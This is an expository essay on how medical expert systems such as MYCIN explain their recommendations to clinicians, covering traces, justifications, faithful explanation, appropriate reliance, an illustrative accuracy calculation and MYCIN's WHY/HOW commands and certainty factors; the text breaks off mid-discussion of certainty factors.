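# Explaining the advice of medical expert systems to the clinicians who answer for the decision

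## Who advises, who decides, and what counts as an explanation

A medical expert system is a computer program that gives clinicians specialist advice on diagnosis or treatment, using knowledge that people have encoded, usually as if-then rules. Researchers began building such programs in the early 1970s. Many newer programs instead base their advice on patterns in patient data. Usually the program recommends and a clinician decides. Researchers who study explanation ask what the program should show the clinician about how it reached a recommendation, and whether showing it leads to better decisions.

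Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on antimicrobial drugs. In sample sessions with the program, a patient has bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, and the likely causes include a staphylococcus. The physician expects penicillin for the staphylococcus, but MYCIN recommends chloramphenicol and gentamicin, relying on gentamicin to treat that organism. The physician then asks why MYCIN didn't recommend penicillin. Clancey's *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* includes several excerpts from these sessions, and their matching numbering suggests that they all describe one patient. The medicine is some fifty years old and should not guide treatment now, but a physician and a program could still disagree in this way.

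MYCIN is an advisory system, a program that recommends a decision to a person. The physician has final responsibility, which means she makes the decision and must answer for it professionally and legally. The advice is a discordant recommendation because it differs from what she expected or would have chosen alone.

Physicians and expert systems disagree fairly often. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-based clinical decision support recommendations with infectious disease specialists* reports that, in a study of bloodstream infections in Lima, Peru, physicians' choices matched the program's top recommendation in 74.59% of cases and some option on its list in 96.14%. Sometimes they are further apart. In *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, an interview study of a pilot system, one clinician called piperacillin/tazobactam "a very far-fetched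 suggestion" as the first drug for a newly arrived patient. The researchers concede that not all of the pilot's recommendations were medically advisable, so the clinician may well have been right. In other cases the physician has missed something, but the disagreement looks the same on the screen.

### Expert systems and learned models

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the MYCIN project's own book, defines an expert system as a program designed to give expert-level solutions to complex problems, to be understandable, and to be flexible enough to take in new knowledge. Its two main parts are a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules of the subject, and an inference engine, which applies those rules to the data about a case. The engine chains rules together, so that "if A then B" and "if B then C" lead from A to C. Many expert systems also have an explanation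 facility, which turns the rules and the record of their use into text that a user can read.

A physician can read and dispute a MYCIN rule such as this one: if the infection is bacterial meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids (drugs that weaken the immune response), then there is evidence for certain organisms, including *E. coli* with a weight of 0.4. Clancey notes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that such a weight is not a pure probability, because it also reflects how important it is to consider that organism when choosing treatment.

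A learned model contains no such list. Its builders choose a mathematical form with adjustable numbers, and a fitting procedure sets the numbers so that the outputs match recorded cases, such as past blood cultures and the drugs that worked against them. If steroids affect the advice, they do so through numbers no physician chose. Some learned models, such as a short scoring table, are small enough to read. A large model's arithmetic can be recorded in full, but the record has no steps a physician would recognise as medical reasoning.

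### What the physician may be asking for

A clinician who asks "Why not penicillin?" could be asking at least four different questions. In the spring of 1979 Swartout, a computer scientist at MIT, asked medical students and fellows to run a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis, and to voice their questions as they went. The trial was informal, and he did not analyze the transcripts systematically. His paper *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* reports that some users wanted to know how the program had calculated a figure, while others wanted to know why its action made sense. A program that can answer the first kind of question may be unable to answer the second.

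A trace reports the steps a system took to reach its output. MYCIN could print one for its decision about penicillin in a case of staphylococcal meningitis. The program had considered penicillin as a treatment of choice, then discounted it because the organism was not definitely sensitive to it, meaning the drug might not work against this strain. Better candidates were available, and on request the program listed six drugs or combinations to which the organism was sensitive, including gentamicin, with the numbers of the two rules involved.

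The physician could also enter the drugs she would have prescribed. In one of Clancey's excerpts, the user proposes ampicillin with gentamicin for *E. coli* and gentamicin alone for the staphylococcus and a third organism, *Klebsiella*. MYCIN found no contraindications but ranked this plan below its own, because gentamicin alone was a third choice against *Klebsiella*, whereas gentamicin with chloramphenicol was a first choice. This reply is useful because it traces the disagreement to a single point that the physician can examine.

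Traces are often less helpful. Swartout prints one that shows the digitalis program moving a thyroid condition from one internal list to another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this is record-keeping, and the medically important point, that the program is about to lower the dose, never appears in plain words.

A justification uses knowledge of the domain to explain why the steps are reasonable. Asked why uncertainty about sensitivity should count so heavily against a standard drug, an infectious disease specialist could answer that many staphylococci make an enzyme that destroys penicillin, and that meningitis leaves little time to find out that the first drug has failed. MYCIN's printed answer contains neither point. Clancey's clearest example of this gap is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The program could apply and cite the rule, but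 it didn't contain the reasons for it, which are that the drug settles in developing bone and blackens the permanent teeth. Swartout compares applying a rule without knowing the reasons for it to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

The missing reason matters most when a physician is considering an exception. A physician who knows that the tetracycline rule protects teeth can weigh damage to the teeth against a dangerous infection that no other available drug will treat. Another MYCIN rule pairs the antibiotic carbenicillin with a drug from the aminoglycoside family against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. Wallis and Shortliffe point out in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that the rule doesn't say why, which is that the two drugs reinforce each other. A physician tempted to drop one of them to spare the patient its side effects would not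 learn from the rule that she would lose this reinforcement.

A justification gives the physician a useful argument to inspect, but it does not prove that a rule is right. Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they believed and followed was correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not reciting steps they had consciously taken. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) withdrew his earlier view that justifications objectively document a rule's correctness. He now saw them as design rationales, and thought people could construct any number of them for or against a rule as circumstances changed.

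Another kind of answer is evidence that the program is generally accurate. MYCIN, for example, has made acceptable recommendations for a library of more than 100 meningitis patients. That is a reason to take its advice seriously, and it may be a strong reason to defer if the program's record on similar cases is clearly better than the physician's own. But this evidence does not address the choice of penicillin or show whether this patient is an exception.

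Accuracy figures also need careful reading. *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* cites a comparison in which algorithms chose drugs that covered the infection in 85.9% of cases, against 84.3% for clinicians. It also warns that models predicting multidrug-resistant bloodstream infection reach only about 0.70 on a standard measure of discrimination. Given one patient with a resistant infection and one without, such a model assigns the higher risk to the patient with the resistant infection about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

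Agreement with physicians is even weaker evidence, because it cannot show who was right when the program and the physicians disagreed. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, a systematic review, adds that studies comparing a program's advice with physicians' decisions outside the treatment workflow measure potential performance and cannot establish that patients do better. In the larger Peruvian study it covers, with 94 physicians and 366 cases, agreement was highest for *E. coli* and lowest for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, so a physician treating *Pseudomonas* should ask for the figure for that organism.

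Finally, the physician may want the facts about this patient that the system used or lacked. In the penicillin case, the program lacked a crucial fact, a definite result showing that the staphylococcus was sensitive to penicillin. If the laboratory has just phoned the physician with that result, the stated objection to penicillin no longer applies. MYCIN might still not recommend penicillin, because it was also designed to keep the number of drugs small and gentamicin covered several organisms at once. The program also checked for allergies, age and pregnancy, and its information on any of these could be wrong or out of date.

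Errors in such facts can be hard to see. In another session that Clancey printed, the user asks whether the program considered that the patient might be receiving steroids, and learns that it had already recorded this as false. Further questions reveal that the user had answered "no" when asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", a person with weakened defences against infection, and that two rules had led from that answer to the conclusion that the patient had received no steroids. A physician who understood "compromised host" more narrowly than the rule's author would have supplied a false fact about steroids without noticing. One of Swartout's users had a similar problem when the digitalis program asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable. It was abnormal but steady, and the user was unsure whether that counted.

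When a recommendation conflicts with the physician's judgment, the patient facts are probably the best place to start. She can check them against the chart in a minute or two, and she often knows things about the patient that nobody has entered.

### Faithful explanations and appropriate reliance

An explanation can be clear and medically sensible but still false. A faithful explanation reports what determined the output. MYCIN's account of penicillin is faithful because the program assembled it from records it made while ranking and rejecting drugs.

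Programmers use the term canned text for sentences that someone writes in advance and attaches to parts of a program. Swartout objects that people can change the code and the sentences independently. Suppose a digitalis program lowers the dose when blood calcium exceeds 10 and displays a stored sentence stating that rule. If a programmer later raises the threshold to 11 and forgets to update the sentence, the program will still display the old explanation. Text generated from the code itself cannot become outdated in this way, though it may be much harder to read.

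A post hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the output exists. For example, a second program might examine a sepsis alarm and highlight the patient's raised lactate as the likely reason. The idea is older than today's learned models. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe earlier work on "reconstructive" explanation, whose designers deliberately separated explaining from problem-solving. The designers argued that human experts do the same, since a specialist explaining a diagnosis does not repeat every step and may use arguments that played no part in reaching it.

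That is a fair description of people, but a post hoc explanation may not be faithful, and somebody has to check whether it is. One warning sign is that explanations of an AI output differ from one another, which researchers call the disagreement problem. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study with 14 clinical experts in Australian critical care, notes that such discrepancies can undermine trust and, at worst, lead to poor clinical decisions.

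A good explanation is meant to produce appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The physician relies appropriately by switching to gentamicin while penicillin sensitivity is in doubt, and by keeping penicillin when a laboratory result and the rest of the case favour it. Lacave and Díez say that, without explanation, users could not reject a wrong recommendation and would hesitate over a right one. Counting how often clinicians agree with a program does not measure appropriate reliance. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of decisions about fluids and blood-pressure drugs, the most common form of agreement came from clinicians who already had the same assessment or plan.

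Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. A physician might prescribe a recommended drug despite an allergy recorded in the chart, or fail to treat evident sepsis because no alert appeared. The second form is easy to overlook because there is no recommendation on the screen to question.

### Other people who need explanations

Wallis and Shortliffe list four functions of explanation in a consultation program: letting people examine the reasoning when errors arise during construction, assuring users that the reasoning is logical, persuading them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and teaching them. These functions serve different people, and persuasion can conflict with the clinician's final responsibility for the decision. She needs an explanation that helps her judge, often within minutes, whether the advice is correct for one patient. An explanation that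 makes unexpected advice more convincing whether or not it is correct doesn't help her do that.

Developers use explanations to find faults. When a dose comes out wrong, a programmer wants the trace of lists and reduction factors that would baffle a physician, and can spend a day on it. Lacave and Díez repeat a warning from earlier work that a badly tailored explanation may be worse than none, which applies to anyone who gives clinicians the developer's version.

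A regulator has to judge a product across all the patients it may affect, so evidence of general accuracy matters far more to a regulator than to a clinician treating one patient. The regulator may also need to know whether clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't base their decision mainly on the recommendation itself.

The patient usually hears about the advice through the clinician. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* cites tools for assessing the risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, whose displays of individual risk factors helped clinicians interpret the output and explain it to patients. Patients with meningitis, or their relatives, will want to know why the physician chose this drug, what it might do to the patient and what the alternative was, and are unlikely to ask for rule numbers. A physician who has only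 the program's recommendation cannot tell them what they want to know.

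## The argument that a responsible clinician needs the reasons

In 1973 Gorry, a researcher at MIT, looked back on his group's program for advising on acute renal failure, a sudden loss of kidney function. The program used decision analysis, which weighs each available action by the probability and value of its possible outcomes. It performed well, but Gorry thought that a program for clinicians in an area such as kidney disease could not rely on decision analysis alone. He named explanation as one of the main problems still to solve. If experts were to use and improve a program directly, he wrote, it "must be able to explain the reasons for its actions" in terms that a physician could understand. Experts needed to see the steps in a deduction and the facts behind them to correct any that were wrong.

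*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the MYCIN project's book, quotes this passage and describes how much it influenced the group. Gorry was writing about the experts who help build a system, but the Stanford researchers extended his demand to the physicians who would consult the finished program. They recall that the need "seemed immediately intuitive", although explanation had not been a primary focus when they first conceived MYCIN. They did not yet have evidence that physicians decide better when a program gives them reasons.

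Swartout supported the same demand by comparing the program with a human consultant. A physician who consults a specialist asks whether the specialist considered some factor, or how much a particular finding affected the conclusion, before deciding what to do. Swartout expected most physicians to reject a program that only collected data and printed an answer.

The comparison between an expert system and a consulting specialist is a good one, but it only partly supports the case for explanation. Physicians often follow a cardiologist's advice without going through every step of the reasoning, because they trust the cardiologist's training and record. The cardiologist has usually also examined the patient, and is professionally accountable for the advice. A program isn't accountable in this way, so more of the responsibility stays with the physician who consults it.

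In *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (1981), Wallis and Shortliffe set out the four functions of explanation already described, including persuading users that unexpected advice is appropriate. They wanted explanations to represent the program's reasoning adequately and to let users examine it at different levels of detail. The program's steps had to be understandable and "seem logical" to users at any level of expertise, though it didn't have to reason as an expert would. The requirement to "seem logical" is a little worrying, because an explanation can seem logical to someone who doesn't know enough to notice that it is wrong.

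### The argument in premises

The early papers don't set the argument out formally, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. The clinician makes the decision and must answer for it.
2. To answer for a decision, she needs reasons for it that she can assess.
3. When the program agrees with her, she still has the reasons she started with.
4. When the program disagrees with her, either the program is wrong or she has missed something, and the recommendation alone doesn't show which.

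Because a clinician answers for the decision, she needs the program's reasons, especially when its advice conflicts with her own judgment. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* comes closest to stating this. It argues that physicians are morally and legally responsible for the consequences of their actions, and so must understand why a recommendation is appropriate.

Some ethicists argue that a clinician who cannot explain an opaque program's output cannot be morally responsible for a decision that rests on it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reply that responsibility for using a tool doesn't require a full account of its workings. Physicians don't fully understand how MRI scanners work, but they still answer for mistakes made with them because they understand enough and have enough control. This seems right, although a scanner is an easier case than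 an advisory system. It produces an image that a radiologist can read and compare with the patient's symptoms, whereas a program that recommends gentamicin has already done the interpreting.

A responsible physician needs reasons she can assess, but it doesn't follow that she needs to know how the program reached its advice. If asked to defend a prescription, she could cite the organism, the laboratory result and the side effects of the alternatives. She could also reply that the program has a better record than she does on cases like this one, that she checked the facts it used, and that she found nothing unusual about the patient. She can assess both answers, and she can give the second without knowing the program's reasoning.

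Still, a good record doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both could say they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is enough to justify a physician in trusting the result, but not in acting on it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of their arguments compelling but reply that reasons for fear remain, beginning with this gap between justified belief and justified action.

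A clinician's agreement with the program is reassuring only if she had her own reasons before she saw the advice. If she sees the recommendation before she has thought the case through, her agreement may add very little to it. She and the program can also make the same mistake, for instance by relying on the same wrong entry in the chart.

The claim that one party to a disagreement must be wrong fits a choice between two options. With six possible antibiotics, the program and the physician could both be wrong, or could have picked different drugs that would work equally well. A bare recommendation doesn't show who is right, but a physician who knows the program's record, and has a fair idea of her own, can estimate how likely each is to be right.

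### How good an explanation has to be

Suppose there are two treatments and exactly one is right for each patient. The clinician alone chooses correctly 80% of the time and the program 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic and come from no study. Out of 1,000 patients, the results are:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
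| Clinician right | 720 | 80 |
| Clinician wrong | 180 | 20 |

The clinician and the program disagree about 260 of the 1,000 patients (26%), and the program is right about 180 of those (69%). A clinician who always defers to the program will therefore be right 90% of the time, compared with 80% on her own, even if the program gives no reasons for its advice.

Now suppose that the program explains itself whenever they disagree, and that she follows its advice unless the explanation makes her doubt it. Let *s* be the probability that the explanation exposes a wrong recommendation, and *f* the probability that it casts false doubt on a right one. Her accuracy is then:

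0.72 + 0.18(1 − *f*) + 0.08*s*

The 0.72 is the share of patients about whom both were right from the start. The next term is the share for whom she correctly defers, and the last is the share for whom she correctly keeps her own judgment. The total exceeds 0.90 only if 0.08*s* is greater than 0.18*f*, so *s*/*f* must exceed 2.25.

If *s* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.1, the explanation leads the clinician to reject wrong advice for 40 patients in every 1,000 and right advice for 18, so accuracy rises to 92.2%. With a weaker explanation, where *s* is 0.3 and *f* is 0.2, those figures are 24 and 36. Accuracy falls to 88.8%, and the clinician would have done better to follow the advice without reading the explanation. The weaker explanation still raises doubt more often about wrong advice than about right advice, but it lowers accuracy because right advice is more than twice as common among the disagreements.

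In effect, the explanation is a diagnostic test for wrong recommendations, with *s* as its sensitivity and *f* as its false-positive rate. The more accurate the program is, the better this test has to be. If the clinician is still right 80% of the time, the required ratio of *s* to *f* rises to 4.75 for a program that is right 95% of the time, and to almost 25 for one that is right 99% of the time. So explanations can help most when the program and the clinician are about equally accurate, and less as the program becomes more accurate than the clinician.

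The calculation also counts all errors as equally bad. If wrongly following the program did twice as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the required ratio would fall by half, to about 1.1. On the other hand, always deferring to the program is a rather low standard to compare against. A clinician with no explanation can still reject its advice when she is very sure of herself or knows something that nobody entered into the program, and an explanation ought to improve on the results she would get that way.

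The independence assumption is probably wrong in practice. Some cases are hard for everyone. Experts who write a program's rules can pass on their own mistakes, and a model trained on clinicians' past decisions can reproduce the mistakes in them. The next table keeps the clinician's accuracy at 80% and the program's at 90%, and varies only how often both are wrong about the same patient.

| Both wrong | They disagree | Program right when they disagree | *s*/*f* needed | Accuracy if *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1 |
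| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | 67% | 2.0 | 93.0% |
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 69% | 2.25 | 92.2% |
| 6% | 18% | 78% | 3.5 | 90.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | no ratio is enough | 89.0% |

As errors overlap more, the clinician has fewer chances to catch the program's mistakes, and the same explanation helps less. In the last row, she would have made every one of the program's mistakes herself, so an explanation can only mislead her. Agreement also becomes less reassuring. When clinician and program agree, they are right 97% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 93% if both are wrong about the same 6% of patients.

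The argument from responsibility therefore needs an empirical premise, because the clinician is better off with reasons only if they help her tell good advice from bad. Whether real explanations help depends on the values of *s* and *f*, which researchers can find only by testing clinicians on cases where the program is sometimes wrong.

### The objection from accuracy

Medicine already relies on many treatments that nobody can fully explain. Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone discovered how it works, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can answer for that decision by pointing to evidence that it helps patients. Critics of the demand for explanation ask why a program with proven accuracy should have to meet a stricter standard.

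They also point out that good-sounding reasons have done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible and easy to explain, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false. Physicians' own reasoning is also often hard to inspect, as Clancey found when he asked them to justify rules they followed. If a hospital chooses the less accurate of two programs because its reasoning is easier to read, some patients may be misdiagnosed as a result.

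Durán and Jongsma defend a version of this view that they call computational reliabilism. They argue that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process behind them produces trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, staff may trust the chemotherapy dose a program calculates because the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program against known solutions and experimental data, from testing whether its results are artefacts of the model, from its history of success and failure, and from expert judgment.

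Durán and Jongsma also attack explanations more directly. Suppose a second algorithm produces a heatmap to show how a black box classified a mole. The physician now has an appealing picture and believes it shows how the black box works, but she can't confirm this, because the second algorithm may be just as opaque as the first. It might ignore variables that mattered. This is a strong objection to a post hoc explanation that nobody has checked, but a much weaker one to MYCIN's trace, which the program assembled from records of its own steps, or to a short scoring table that a physician can add up herself. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent about transparency. They present their account as one that doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

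The main reply to the objection is that average accuracy doesn't show whether this patient is an exception. Swartout made this point about the rules of thumb in expert systems, which may work well in most cases but give wrong answers in unusual ones. The comparison with drugs supports him. Psychiatrists may not know exactly how lithium works, but they know that it can harm the kidneys and that dehydration can raise its level in the blood, so they know a good deal about which patients need caution. A program's bare recommendation comes without that kind of information.

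Suppose the invented program's 90% accuracy is an average over two groups of patients. It is right for 95% of ordinary patients, who make up four-fifths of the total, but for only 70% of the rest. The clinician is right for 80% of patients in both groups, and within each group her errors are independent of the program's. When the two disagree, the program is right 83% of the time for ordinary patients but only 37% of the time for the others. If she knew which group a patient belonged to, she could defer to the program for ordinary patients and keep her own choice for the others. Her overall accuracy would then be 92%, compared with 90% if she always deferred.

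However, she could make that improvement without knowing anything about the program's reasoning, if a line on the screen warned her that the program performs poorly for patients like this one. Defenders of the accuracy objection can fairly say that developers should measure and report accuracy for each important group, and restrict the program to tested uses. The reply to them is strongest for exceptions that nobody has counted, such as a rare combination of illnesses or a fact the program has no place to record. No accuracy figure exists for those patients, but a reason can help because the clinician may see that it doesn't apply. Swartout adds that an explanation can help a user discover that a system is working outside its expertise.

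A slightly less accurate program can also lead to better decisions for patients. Suppose clinicians don't trust the 90% program and reject half of its discordant advice more or less at random, so that *s* and *f* are both 0.5. Their accuracy is then 85%. A program that is right only 88% of the time, but whose explanations produce an *s* of 0.5 and an *f* of 0.1, would raise their accuracy to 91%. This is a reason to test both programs in use, not to assume that the explainable one will do better.

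In a 2025 review of the arguments for and against requiring explanations, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations. That distinction seems sensible, because a clinician who reviews the advice may catch some of the program's mistakes from her own knowledge, and a demonstrated record may be enough to make the program worth using. The argument for giving her reasons is then that they could help her find the remaining mistakes, and its strength will vary with the program and the decision.

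### Four conditions for the argument to work

Reasons help a clinician carry out her responsibility only if she has time to examine them, is competent to judge them, has evidence that didn't come from the system, and is free to refuse the advice. Any of these conditions can be missing even when the explanation is faithful and well written.

Clinicians may not have time to examine the program's reasons. Fox (1990), in the editorial *Safe expert systems*, notes that people in fields such as medicine and industrial process control may need decisions urgently, even though the information is incomplete and nobody has fully worked out the options. Frequent disagreements can also take up much of a clinician's time. In the invented example with independent errors, the clinician and the program disagree on 26% of patients. A physician who consulted the program twenty times in a day would then have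 about five disagreements to resolve. If examining the reasons took ten minutes each time, she would need most of an hour, and she'd be tempted to skip it when the ward was busy.

Nicholls (1990), in *Book reviews*, observed that some expert systems show the user their chain of reasoning, but he thought few users would be able to evaluate it. He expected the display to make the system look more correct instead of revealing that it could be wrong. Nicholls, who worked in computing at Oxford, gave no data for this, but the difficulty he identified is real. A physician may consult a program because she knows little about the subject, which makes it hard for her to notice a weak step in its reasoning. Fox cites research that experts make good decisions partly because they can recognise when a general rule has an exception. A clinician needs that ability to evaluate a program's reasoning, and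 can't rely on an explanation to supply it.

Wallis and Shortliffe tried to make explanations fit the user. Their prototype let people rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. When a user at level 3 asked how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones, it explained only that the glands raise calcium in the blood and that the calcium causes the stones. On request, it added the breakdown of bone and the rise in calcium in the urine. Shorter explanations are easier to follow, but a user cannot question a step that the program leaves out, and a beginner may not know when to ask for more.

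A physician who has only the program's account of its reasoning can check whether it makes sense, but not whether its facts are true. To check the facts, she needs the patient, the chart, a laboratory result or a colleague. In the MYCIN case, a phone call from the laboratory about penicillin sensitivity would have let her test the program's stated objection. Her source has to be independent of the one the program used. If the program took a mistaken allergy from the chart, rereading the chart will seem to confirm the allergy, while asking the patient might correct the mistake.

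**Power to refuse.** Fox argues that designers should let a skilled supervisor override the system where this is practical and appropriate. A button marked "reject" may not be enough to give clinicians that power. If accepting the advice takes one click but refusing it means writing a justification and answering a manager's questions, some clinicians will accept advice they doubt. They also need an alternative to choose. Durán and Jongsma discuss the fear that algorithms will deprive patients of a say in their treatment, and they trace the problem to systems that offer only one option, whether or not anyone can see how the system works. They recommend a ranked list of suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects. Such a list would also make refusal easier for the physician, since she could compare the program's first choice with its second.

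The calculation with *s* and *f* assumes that the physician has time to read an explanation, can judge it, and can refuse the advice. If she lacks the time or cannot judge the explanation, *s* will be low however good the text is. If she cannot refuse, *s* and *f* are both zero because her doubts cannot change the treatment, and she would be responsible for a decision she didn't really make.

### Similar worries outside medicine

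By 1989 people were raising similar concerns about expert systems in other fields. Fox describes a BBC television programme from that year in which British and American practitioners and critics debated the dangers of using them in medicine, industry and the armed forces. He also reports calls to restrict unsupervised or autonomous systems where safety was at stake, citing the Boden Report, which a working party chaired by Margaret Boden wrote for Britain's Council for Science and Society.

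The report, *Benefits and risks of knowledge-based systems*, covered finance, law, education, health and military uses. Three reviewers, including Nicholls, discussed it in *Book reviews* (1990), by Ravetz, Neale and colleagues. According to Hawkins, who worked in industry, the report warned against accepting a system's advice uncritically and particularly emphasized military systems that could take consequential action with no human authority in the decision. He agreed with that emphasis, partly because military secrecy keeps such systems from public scrutiny, but complained that the report had little to offer industry.

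Thomas, the remaining reviewer, notes that the working party was "pleasantly surprised" to find few dangerous or undesirable applications in use. He thought this fair given the limited knowledge of the time, but would have preferred the report to rule out safety-critical uses altogether.

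## How rule-based expert systems explain their advice

MYCIN could show a clinician a good deal of the reasoning behind its advice because its builders had written its medical knowledge as separate rules that a person could read. The program never entered routine clinical use, but later designers borrowed its methods of explanation or tried to fix their faults.

### From a question to a recommendation

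Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* includes excerpts from a consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The laboratory has not yet identified the organism, but a stained slide shows a gram-negative rod, a rod-shaped bacterium that doesn't hold the violet dye of the Gram stain. After about fifty questions, MYCIN lists four possible identities, including *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, and recommends gentamicin, with a note that this one drug covers all four.

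MYCIN stores each fact about a case as an object, an attribute and a value, such as "organism 1, identity, *Pseudomonas*". It gives each fact a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

The program eventually had about 500 rules connecting these facts. Rule 036 is typical: if the organism is gram-negative, is a rod, and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (certainty factor 0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. The three conditions are the rule's premises.

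MYCIN uses its rules by backward chaining, which means that it starts from what it wants to know and works back to the facts it needs:

1. It takes a goal, such as the identity of the organism, and collects every rule whose conclusion bears on that goal.
2. It compares the premises of each rule with the facts it already has, and discards any rule with a premise it knows to be false.
3. If a premise depends on a missing fact, finding that fact becomes a sub-goal, and the program collects the rules that bear on it.
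4. If the rules can't supply the fact, the program asks the physician. If she doesn't know either, it ignores the rule that needed the fact and carries on.

Every medical question on the screen therefore has a rule behind it. Shortliffe, who began the project, first used this for debugging. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, he added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that a physician could use the same display if it were in English.

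Translating the rules into English was fairly easy because they had so few kinds of parts. Scott, Clancey and colleagues report in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that the programmers built all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions. For each function they wrote an English pattern with blanks, which the program filled in from the rule. A new rule made from the standard parts needed no new text. If somebody changed a rule, its English version changed too, so it could not become outdated, as canned text can when code changes.

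The program also kept a record of each consultation, which the researchers called the history tree. Each entry was a goal, with a note of whether the program pursued it by asking the physician or by trying rules. For each rule, the tree showed whether it succeeded and, if it failed, which premise caused the failure. Each sub-goal appeared beneath the rule that required it.

### Moving up and down the chain

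The physician can move through this record with two commands. WHY moves up from a question towards the goal it serves, and HOW moves down from a statement to its evidence.

In a dialogue that Scott and colleagues print, MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It says it has already established that the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen. It then gives the rest of the rule: if the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. When the physician types WHY again, the program gives the higher-level goal, which is to use the category to help determine the organism's identity, and prints the rule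 that connects the two.

She then asks HOW the program determined the organism's need for oxygen. It cites a rule that gave 0.8 for growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 for growth only without it. When she asks how it determined that the organism is gram-negative, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question she had answered.

That short reply separates what the physician told the program from what the program worked out. Another of van Melle's examples shows how much this difference can matter. Three WHY commands lead to a rule for deciding which organisms need treatment, and one of its premises is that the organism's identity is known. When the user asks HOW, the reply shows that the user had been unsure of the identity and that a rule had supplied "group A streptococcus" with a certainty factor of only 0.29. A physician who thought the patient needed no treatment would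 have found the weak point in the case for treatment.

The history tree also helps when the physician expected a different answer. If she expected a streptococcus but MYCIN favours *E. coli*, she can ask why it ruled out streptococcus. The program then looks up the rules that could have reached that conclusion and reports why they failed. In the printed example, the only such rule required a spherical organism, and the program had recorded this one as definitely a rod. She can then ask the laboratory to look at the slide again. But if the experts wrote no rule for the organism she has in mind, the program has no failed rule to report, and she can't tell whether they rejected that possibility or forgot it.

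### What a certainty factor tells the physician

To get the numbers in these explanations, MYCIN multiplies the certainty of a rule's least certain premise by the strength of the rule. A rule of strength 0.8 whose premises have certainties of 1.0 and 0.6 therefore contributes 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48.

When two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors *x* and *y*, the program combines them like this:

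*x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

If two rules support a conclusion with certainties of 0.7 and 0.4, their combined certainty is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82, because the second rule closes 40% of the 0.3 gap that the first leaves below full certainty. The order of the rules doesn't change the total, which can't exceed 1. The program combines evidence against the conclusion separately and subtracts it.

A physician can use these figures to find the rule that contributed most to a conclusion. In one printed session, the physician had given *E. coli* a certainty of 0.3, and three rules then raised the total to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. Working backwards through the formula shows that the rules contributed about 0.24, 0.15 and 0.42. A physician who doubts the conclusion should check the third rule first.

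It is much less clear what 0.74 means on its own. In the same session, MYCIN gave 0.7 to *Bacteroides*, 0.4 to *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and smaller values to five other organisms. The eight figures add up to about 2.5, so they cannot be probabilities, because a single organism has only one identity and the probabilities of its possible identities cannot total more than 1.

Adams's *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* showed what certainty factors correspond to in probability theory. For evidence in favour of a hypothesis, the certainty factor is the share of the existing doubt that the evidence removes. It measures a change in belief, so it can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. In Adams's example, evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9, which removes half the doubt and gives a factor of 0.5. The same evidence raises another from 0.2 to 0.8, which gives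 0.75. The second hypothesis has the higher factor but is still less probable, so a physician who read down the list from the largest factor would start with the wrong one.

Adams also found a hidden assumption in the combining formula. It agrees with probability theory only if the pieces of evidence are statistically independent, and that limits which numbers can go together. Let *k* be the odds against the hypothesis before any evidence. If two favourable findings are independent both among patients in general and among those with the disease, their certainty factors must satisfy:

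*x* + *y* + *kxy* ≤ 1

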